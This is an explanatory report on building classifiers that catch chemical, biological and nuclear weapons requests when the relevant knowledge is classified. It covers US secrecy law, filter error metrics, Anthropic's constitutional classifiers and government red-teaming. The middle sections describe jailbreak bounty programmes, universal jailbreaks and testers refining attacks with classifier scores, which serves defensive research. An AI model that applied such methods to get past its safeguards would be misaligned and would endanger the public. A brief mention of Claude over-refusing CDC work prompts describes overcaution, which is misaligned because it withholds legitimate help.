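# Building dangerous-knowledge classifiers without giving classified data to AI developers

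## Classified weapons knowledge and the filters meant to catch it

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public use filters, called classifiers, that score conversations as concerning or benign so that the company can block or review the concerning ones. Some classifiers look for requests that could help a person build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. These are hard to build because some of the knowledge needed to recognize such requests is classified.

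An AI company has the model, the filter and the users' conversations, but the people who best know which questions matter to a weapons builder mostly work for governments. Much of what they know is classified. The law restricts it to people with a clearance and a need to know, and an official who passes it to anyone else risks prosecution. The company also owes its users privacy and cannot simply give the government their chats to sort. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, faced both limits when it built a nuclear filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that working within them was harder than the technical work.

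Governments, companies and researchers have tried to get around the problem by building filters from public rules, testing models inside classified networks, listing warning signs that officials are allowed to share, and experimenting with hardware that hides its contents from its operator. The limits of each approach depend on what the law protects and what a filter needs to work.

### What US law keeps secret

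Most American government secrets are classified under the president's authority. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an authorized official to classify information only after deciding that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, and the information must concern one of eight subjects listed in the order, which include weapons of mass destruction. The official then chooses a level based on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

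A separate law covers nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that followed kept it. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category, which is why information on how civilian power reactors work is mostly public.

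The Department of Energy reads Restricted Data as "born classified", according to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995). This means the data are secret from the moment they exist, without an official declaring them so, even if nobody in government helped produce them. Current regulations presume that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification rules on it.

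The rules treat private work somewhat differently. The department may classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, but according to the eCFR only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision. The rules apply to any person or company that generates information that could turn out to be Restricted Data. If an AI company's employee wrote a test question that happened to fit the definition, the regulations do not plainly settle whether it would be presumptively secret or would stay unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary classified it. The one famous court case over the rule, against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, concerned a private publisher.

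Level and category are separate labels. The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification Brochure for DOE HQ* lists three levels and four categories: Restricted Data, two categories derived from it, and the national security information covered by the executive order. For example, NNSA (2026) described a cloud computing environment it announced with Amazon Web Services as the first cloud with enterprise authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, where "Secret" is the level and "Restricted Data" is the category. The distinction matters in practice because rules for one category do not necessarily hold for another, as the National Research Council pointed out.

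A clearance alone gives access to neither kind of information. Under the Obama administration's order, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. An AI engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot browse weapons files. An engineer who has properly learned a secret also cannot take it back to the office and put it into a training set, because classified information may not leave official premises without authorization, and anyone who shares it outside the executive branch must make sure that the recipient protects it just as well. People who extract or summarize classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so practice conversations that restate a secret report have the same classification as the report.

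Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) allows an agency to share it for a "lawful Government purpose", which means any activity the government recognizes as within its legal authority. The agency should sign a written agreement with a private recipient where it can, and that agreement binds the recipient to the handling rules. Sharing on these terms does not count as publication. This makes the category convenient for helping a company build a filter, because the government can hand over a document and still keep it off the internet. The rules do not cover information that a company produced for itself and keeps on its own systems.

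### Nuclear secrets and published biology

How much of the dangerous knowledge is secret varies by weapon. For nuclear weapons, the eCFR tells officials to presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. They presume that basic science, civilian reactors (except uranium enrichment) and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are not. A nuclear filter has to allow a student's question about reactor physics and block one that gets close to the restricted details, but the engineer who builds it isn't allowed to see those details.

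An unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data does not declassify it, so a detail can be available in a library and still be legally secret. But when officials decide whether new information should be Restricted Data, they consider, among other factors, whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible.

The same list includes chemistry, biology and medicine as basic science, which is presumed unclassified, and there is no equivalent of Restricted Data for chemical and biological weapons. Officials can classify information about these weapons under the executive order, but only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and the order forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. They normally can't classify a university laboratory's independent paper on a dangerous pathogen. Much of the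 relevant knowledge is therefore published, scattered through a far larger body of harmless work.

In these fields, government experts often help by knowing which of several thousand papers matter, which published methods fail in practice, and which two findings become worrying when read together. Such a selection can also be secret, because the executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not. Still, a company can hire biologists who know the open literature, and it can probably get further without official help in biology than in nuclear weapons, where governments deliberately keep information out of the literature.

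### From text to score to action

The word "classifier" has two easily confused meanings in this field. The Energy Department's regulations use it for a trained person who marks documents as secret, while in machine learning it means a program that sorts inputs into groups.

The program converts the text of a conversation, which may include the user's messages, the model's replies or both, into numbers. It passes those numbers through a network of adjustable values called weights to produce a score, for instance between 0 (benign) and 1 (concerning). If the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen beforehand, say 0.8, the system may cut off the reply, send the conversation to a human reviewer or a second program, or only log it.

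The threshold is a policy choice as much as a technical one. Lowering it catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more coursework and news discussion, while raising it reduces both. A better filter eases this tradeoff, but no threshold eliminates it unless the scores of dangerous and innocent conversations do not overlap.

Anthropic compares its nuclear filter to an email spam filter. The comparison explains the mechanics well, but it explains the source of the labels less well. Millions of people can recognize junk mail and report it, while few can recognize a question that only a weapons designer would ask, and most of those few are not allowed to explain how they know.

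### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a filter performs, and published results often give only some of them. In an invented example, a filter checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly concerning.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

- Detection rate = flagged concerning ÷ all concerning = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
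- False positive rate = flagged benign ÷ all benign = 198 ÷ 9,900 = 2%
- Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all conversations = (90 + 9,702) ÷ 10,000 = 97.9%
- Precision = flagged concerning ÷ all flagged = 90 ÷ 288 = 31%

Accuracy is the least helpful figure here, although it sounds the most impressive. A program that never flagged anything would catch nobody, but it would classify 9,900 of these 10,000 conversations correctly. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than that of the filter in the table.

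Precision is the figure a reviewer lives with: in the table, about seven flags in ten are false alarms. It depends heavily on how common the concerning conversations are. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of conversations that are truly concerning. Then

precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On a test set in which half the prompts are concerning, the same filter, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 2%, has a precision of 98%. On live traffic where one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, it would catch nine of the ten concerning conversations in every million and wrongly flag about 20,000 others, which is more than 2,000 false alarms for each real catch. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations in AI systems as rare, so the second calculation is closer to real use, where a false positive rate that looked negligible in a test can produce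 more flags than reviewers can handle.

A filter can also do well on a small test by luck. If it raises no false alarms on 100 benign prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts, that upper bound falls to 0.3%. Both figures assume that the test prompts resemble what real users write, which is doubtful when the prompts are synthetic (written by an AI model for the test).

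### Training, checking, and testing the model behind the filter

All four measures require knowing the true status of every conversation. When only the government knows that status, the company cannot calculate any of them by itself, so checking a filter is a different job from training it.

Engineers train a filter by adjusting its weights until its scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Somebody has to supply the examples and labels, or at least rules from which an AI model can generate them. The finished filter reflects the knowledge in those examples or rules in some form, and it runs on the company's servers for as long as the company uses it.

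Checking a filter requires less disclosure than training one. The checker needs fresh conversations, the filter's decisions on them and the right answers, which nobody else has to know. For the nuclear filter, the company generated synthetic prompts and ran them through it, and NNSA judged whether the scores matched the labels it expected. The right answers stay separate from the filter only until the company's engineers use the checker's verdicts to improve it. The check then becomes part of the training, and the filter contains whatever the verdicts revealed. The test also loses some of its value, since the engineers have tuned the filter to pass it.

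Neither job establishes whether the AI model behind the filter is dangerous. To find out, experts question the model itself, often by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it do what it should not), and judge whether its answers would help a weapons builder. A company wants to know both how dangerous the model is and how well the filter works, because a model without useful weapons knowledge needs no weapons filter, and one with a good deal of it may be tolerable behind a good filter. The results are easy to confuse. If the testers leave the filter on and get no dangerous answers, they have learned something about the whole product but cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the filter blocked it.

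### Where secrets can pass to the company

A company can learn a secret without receiving a secret document. The Energy Department's *Management of Restricted Data*, published in the eCFR, addresses this risk. When people with access to Restricted Data find something in the open literature that appears secret, they may not confirm that it is or comment on its accuracy. Even though the text is already public, an expert's confirmation would tell readers which of the many claims in circulation to believe. Agencies must also restrict the department's classification guides, the handbooks that tell officials what is secret, to people with a need to know, even when the guides are unclassified.

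Work on a filter consists largely of such yeses and noes. They can pass to the company at five points.

1. Training examples. If an expert writes them from classified knowledge, the secret may be there in plain words. The finished filter may be a problem as well, because the regulations count as classified matter anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A filter that met that description could not lawfully run on ordinary commercial servers.
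2. Labels. The text may be entirely public, or the company may have written it, and the expert adds one word, "concerning" or "benign". Over enough examples those words trace the outline of what the government worries about.
3. Test questions. A question shows what the examiner thinks worth asking, and it may take a secret fact for granted. The marking guide beside it is more sensitive still, since it contains the answers.
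4. Individual results. A company that knows its filter flagged a certain conversation, and hears that this was a mistake, has learned the label. When experts test the model instead of the filter, marking an answer correct confirms a technical claim, which is what the rule on public comment forbids.
5. Overall scores. A single percentage for a whole test gives away least.

Reporting individual results can reveal far more information than reporting only an overall score. Suppose the government has 200 test conversations, each either concerning or benign. If it tells the company which of the filter's decisions were right, it gives away up to 200 bits of information, one for each yes-or-no label. The total number of right decisions can take only 201 values, from 0 to 200, so reporting only the total gives away at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits.

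Repeated scoring weakens this protection. If a company reverses its filter's decision on one conversation and asks for a new total, it can tell that conversation's label from whether the total rises or falls by one. This works only if the company knows which conversation it changed, so the government can make it much harder by keeping the questions secret. If the government also limits how often it reports a score, the company has few totals to compare.

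## A filter built from written rules: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A company can build a weapons filter without any government secrets by starting from a written list of what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) describes a method for doing this and calls the list a constitution. An AI model uses the rules to write example conversations, and engineers train the filter on them.

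The filter is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get past the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. They reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a person without expertise needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them.

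Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple calculation. Suppose an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance of getting each step right. With the filter in place, the novice gets an equally detailed answer 60% of the time, and otherwise a partial answer that gives a 50% chance. The chance per step falls only to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%, but over 50 steps the chance of getting everything right falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, about 0.0002%. They offer these numbers only as an illustration. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries, whereas a real novice who got a step wrong could ask again, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

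### From rules to training data

The paper includes the full constitution for one filter, which covers chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content is less than a page long and covers the stages of a weapons effort, from getting hold of a chemical to delivering it, as well as ways around export controls and supplier checks. For the chemicals themselves, it refers to Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments had already negotiated these schedules, the part of the list that needed weapons expertise, and the treaty's organization publishes them online.

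The list of harmless content is much longer. It covers dozens of ordinary chemistry topics, such as cooking, batteries and school experiments, as well as "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, presumably so that the filter learns to recognize one subject rather than harm in general. Adding this list improved the filter significantly.

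The engineers then make the training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to answer questions but not to refuse them, writes questions for every category in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
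3. A model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The engineers add a pool of harmless questions collected from contractors.

Each synthetic conversation gets its label from the rule used to generate it, not from a government expert, so the label cannot reveal classified information. The engineers also don't need customers' chats for training.

The 2025 system had two filters, both of them language models that the engineers had trained further for this one job. The input filter scored the user's prompt. The output filter scored the answer while the model was still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Its training minimized

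loss = λ · *L*ₙₑₓₜ + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *k* tokens)), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*,

where *T* is the length of the answer and *y* is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate *p* moves away from the label. *L*ₙₑₓₜ measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts. Because the sum includes every partial answer, a filter that recognizes a harmful answer early gets a lower loss than one that recognizes it only at the end. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful content got out before the cutoff in about 1.2% of cases.

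### The first tests

The first large test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs cash-reward programs for finding security flaws, and 183 were active over two months. They tried to make the model answer ten forbidden questions, which Anthropic had chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing hazardous. The top reward was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400.

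To grade the answers, the researchers made a marking key from an unguarded, helpful-only model's answers to the same questions. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer earned at least half as many marks as that model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and refusing that much should make a filter harder to get past.

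The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. They used smaller models, a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research, 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters on. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

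The 4.4% success rate reflects Claude's own training as well as the filters. The training alone would have stopped 14% of the attacks, and the filters stopped about 95% of the rest (1 − 4.4 ÷ 86). The low refusal figure also depends on the constitution's narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

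The automated tests had turned up no universal jailbreak, but human attackers found one within days. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the filter covering chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to break it. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real criminals, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week.

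### The 2026 successor

The original filters judged the prompt and the answer separately, so the output filter could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single filter that reads the answer alongside the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it.

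In the final version, that first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers (activations) that the model produces anyway as it writes:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. It checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger filter. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

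Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight target answers in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
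| One filter reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the old design. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, since attackers learn as they go. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Those in the reward program also found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but expert testers outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

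Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% more computing and reduces refusals by 87%, from 0.38% in January 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the more recent version of the old design, shown in the table, refusals fell by only about a third. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 exchanges in every million. If ten in a million are truly concerning, as in the previous section's example, at least 490 of the 500 flags are false alarms.

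### What current Claude models use

Anthropic still writes constitutions for its filters. It released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it had not yet worked out a narrower boundary. Requests that the filter flags go to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the filter that August. Staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, then used it to make new training data and retrained the filter. Biology requests diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful content, but it published no detection rate.

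Anthropic now uses these filters on models that could do serious damage. It judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released Fable 5.1 with its existing biological safeguards. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

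Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, for eleven months, its biology filters had not been running on its contractors' exchanges with the models. Constantin (2026) describes this gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Government testers

Two government bodies that test AI models have checked these filters, mainly by trying to break them: CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Both work with companies under voluntary agreements.

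According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave the two institutes prototypes before release, versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the design and its known weaknesses, the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests, and access to the filter's scores. With the scores, testers can tell how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding and improve it step by step, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether the filter blocked it.

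The testers found a range of weaknesses, some after release, and Anthropic used the findings to repair and strengthen the filters. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch couldn't fix, so the company restructured its safeguards.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had similar help. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing its biology safeguards in May 2025. The testers had models with some protections removed, prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue where a real attacker would probably have lost access. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and its classifiers' training. UK AISI thought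 the safeguards became substantially stronger. Toward the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their systems. Nearly all the confidential information in these checks went from the companies to the governments. The testers had to hand back only the attacks that worked, which are mostly knowledge about software that officials can share without revealing anything about weapons.

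For the same reason, the checks don't show whether the rules cover the right topics. Anthropic and OpenAI describe ways to get forbidden content past a filter, but neither reports that a government tester pointed out a dangerous topic missing from its rules. The testers had seen the content policies, so they may have raised such gaps privately, or they may have found none.

### Whether public knowledge is enough

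The case for relying on public knowledge is that a filter can recognize a subject without containing its secrets. For example, a filter based on the chemical-weapons constitution can block every detailed question about producing a listed chemical without information about which production methods work. It will block questions about methods that fail as well as methods that work, and the company loses little by blocking both.

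A company can also make up for what it doesn't know by blocking more. In an extreme case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, so it hardly needed to know which parts were dangerous. This caused a great many false alarms for students, patients and doctors. Expert knowledge, secret or not, lets a company target the dangerous parts more precisely and block fewer harmless requests.

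But the people who write the rules can't always tell which ordinary-looking details matter. Anthropic acknowledges that harmful and beneficial biology often look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The company also expects sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous work as normal research. If a sensitive detail looks like routine engineering, the rule-writers may leave it out of the harmful list or put its whole topic on the harmless one. The second mistake is worse because the AI model would then generate many examples on that topic labeled harmless, which would train the filter to let the topic through.

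The company would also have trouble discovering the mistake, because its tests come from the same knowledge as its rules. Suppose 100 users ask about dangerous topics, and 20 of them ask about something the rule-writers never considered. The filter catches 95% of the other 80, which is 76 people, and none of the 20. Its real detection rate is 76%, but a test built from the company's own list would show 95%, even with more questions.

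The marking keys have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues made theirs from an unguarded AI model's answers, so the keys measured how closely an attacker's answer resembled that model's. They found that the keys sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from information a person could act on. A weapons expert could make that distinction better, but for some weapons the expert's reasons would be classified.

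How much this matters depends on the weapon. For chemical weapons, public treaty lists answer much of the question. In biology, outside scientists can review the rules using published research, as they did for Fable 5. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because of Restricted Data. Anthropic's prototype constitution already covered them, but the company also asked NNSA for help with a separate filter.

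## Testing Claude inside a Top Secret cloud

NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, before it helped Anthropic build a filter. NNSA's experts could not share their questions with Anthropic, so Anthropic supplied the model and the experts questioned it inside a computing environment approved for Top Secret information. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to have a model evaluated in such an environment with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons.

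The public learned of the testing that November, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA staff had started by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. Under a pilot program due to run through February 2025, they then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Anthropic withheld the findings because the testing was sensitive.

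Anthropic ran its own biology studies and worked with outside biodefense experts. For nuclear weapons, the government did the red-teaming directly because the information is unusually sensitive, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). Anthropic shared what it had learned about finding and reducing risks from other kinds of weapons, and NNSA adapted this to nuclear weapons without sharing the government's knowledge of what to test for.

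NNSA was also interested in using Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic wrote that the first evaluation examined how AI models might help address nuclear risks as well as add to them.

### What the arrangement protects

A red-teaming session can reveal more than a fixed list of test questions, because the expert chooses each question after reading the previous answer. If an answer contains a mistake, the expert may pursue it or let it pass, and a knowledgeable reader could learn something from either choice. If NNSA's staff had typed the same questions into the public version of Claude, the transcripts would have ended up on commercial servers, and anyone at the company who could read them would have seen the experts' judgments as well as their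 questions.

Claude's answers may need protection too. A model trained on public text might combine scattered facts into something that an expert recognizes as secret. The expert could not tell Anthropic without confirming the secret, which the rules on Restricted Data forbid. Inside a classified environment, testers can record the answer and discuss why it matters with colleagues who have the same access. Testing there also requires no conversations from Anthropic's customers, so it avoids the company's privacy problem.

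Anthropic's posts on the project do not explain who could log in or read the transcripts. The closest public description comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the government, but it covers the Pentagon's systems, which may differ from NNSA's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provided the model for the Pentagon's deployment. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter the model or shut it off afterwards. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see those scores either. If NNSA's arrangement was similar, Anthropic could learn about the tests only from what the agency chose to tell it.

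### What the company and the public lose

NNSA can't show Anthropic a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons if the question, the answer and the reason it is dangerous are all secret, whereas UK AISI could give the company the attacks that got past its filters. Someone in the government first has to write a version that Anthropic is allowed to receive. NNSA did this at least once, when it used its red-teaming to draw up the list of risk indicators that the nuclear filter is based on. Anthropic says this came after a year of testing.

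The tested model also becomes outdated, because a Claude model deployed on the Pentagon's systems does not change after installation. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone may use it. The newest model available for classified work therefore lags behind the newest public one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about eight months old when NNSA's pilot was due to end in February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month. Anthropic found that within a year its models went from scoring below world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. Over a similar period, the share of challenges the models solved on a public hacking test rose from about 5% to about a third. Their knowledge of nuclear weapons may have improved more slowly,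 because governments keep so much of this information out of the text that models learn from, but Anthropic has published no comparable figures. In March and August 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA's evaluations were continuing, but it did not name the models.

The public accounts also leave out which of Claude's protections were switched on. Claude Gov's monitor, unlike the commercial version's filters, cannot intervene during a conversation. In 2025, the commercial version refused some work prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. If NNSA's testers had the same version, some of their reassuring results may have been refusals too. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened, though NNSA presumably can.

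Outsiders have very little information about the results. In its March 2025 progress report, Anthropic gave scores and charts for hacking and biology. It also described an experiment in which novices planned how to obtain a biological weapon, and even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic gave the nuclear work one paragraph, in which it explained how the partnership operated and called it a success but reported no results. It concluded that its models had not reached the point at which it would consider them a substantially greater risk to national security. Anthropic didn't say in the report whether NNSA agreed, or how much the conclusion depended on the agency's tests.

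Classification explains only part of this silence, since the government could probably release an overall score without exposing the questions. The government also has reason to be careful because would-be weapons builders would learn from a worrying score that Claude was worth asking. Publishing only the reassuring scores would not help for long, because readers would soon take a missing score as a bad one.

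In November 2024, Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. It has since described how the partnership worked and offered other AI companies its approach to building the filter. This information could help those companies set up a similar project but would not let them check NNSA's conclusions about Claude.

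### The order to stop using Claude

The arrangement also depends on the government wanting to continue. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. When Axios reported on the pilot a month later, Donald Trump had just won the election, and it was unclear whether such testing would continue under him.

For about a year after Trump took office, relations between Anthropic and the Energy Department seemed to grow closer. They announced the nuclear filter in August 2025 and, late that year, a partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic listed the filter among its past projects with the department, along with the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear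 weapons.

The break came from a dispute with the Pentagon unrelated to nuclear testing. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

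Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it was funding wherever they were using Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company, according to government records described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted a milder public statement on March 6, in which an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

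The court's description does not name the projects that NNSA stopped. But red-teaming Claude requires using it, so a pause on all work that used Anthropic's AI would have covered any testing then under way. The president's order did not distinguish between agencies that used Claude to write reports and agencies that tested whether it was dangerous.

The order was an odd security measure for this kind of work. It made the government's own nuclear experts stop checking what weapons information Claude would reveal, but the public could still use Claude, so anyone seeking that information could keep trying to get it. The nuclear filter was less exposed to the order because Anthropic runs it on its own traffic, but the stop-work orders could have covered any help NNSA was still giving with it.

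### What the courts have changed

Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the president's order on March 26. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies, starting seven days later, from enforcing the president's order or anything they had done in response to it. This appears to have covered NNSA's stop-work orders, since the Energy Department was a defendant. The agencies could still take any lawful action that had been open to them before the president's order, so NNSA could end the testing for a reason of its own, such as a preference for another company's model.

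Lin ruled on the main claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that eight civilian agencies, including the Energy Department, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The agencies had argued that they were merely choosing between optional AI models, which they called "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this because agency after agency had said it was carrying out the president's order, and because Anthropic had lost those agencies as clients and could no longer seek new business from them.

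Lin also decided to make the block permanent, though agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. The government had pointed out that it had not yet terminated those contracts. Lin attributed this to her earlier injunction, which had restored the situation that existed before February 27.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. That reasoning has little bearing on NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department and had been testing Claude for dangerous knowledge. Lin's August ruling was still in effect when the appeals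 court ruled.

Together, the rulings removed the president's order as a reason for NNSA to avoid Claude, but they did not require the agency to resume using it. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the agency is testing Claude for nuclear risks again. Other parts of the government did return to Anthropic. In April 2026, the company and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, its restricted model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. The ruling mentions no such project at NNSA.

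If NNSA has not resumed testing, its experts have not examined Anthropic's most capable current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, under this arrangement. Their findings on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a poor guide to either of the newer models.

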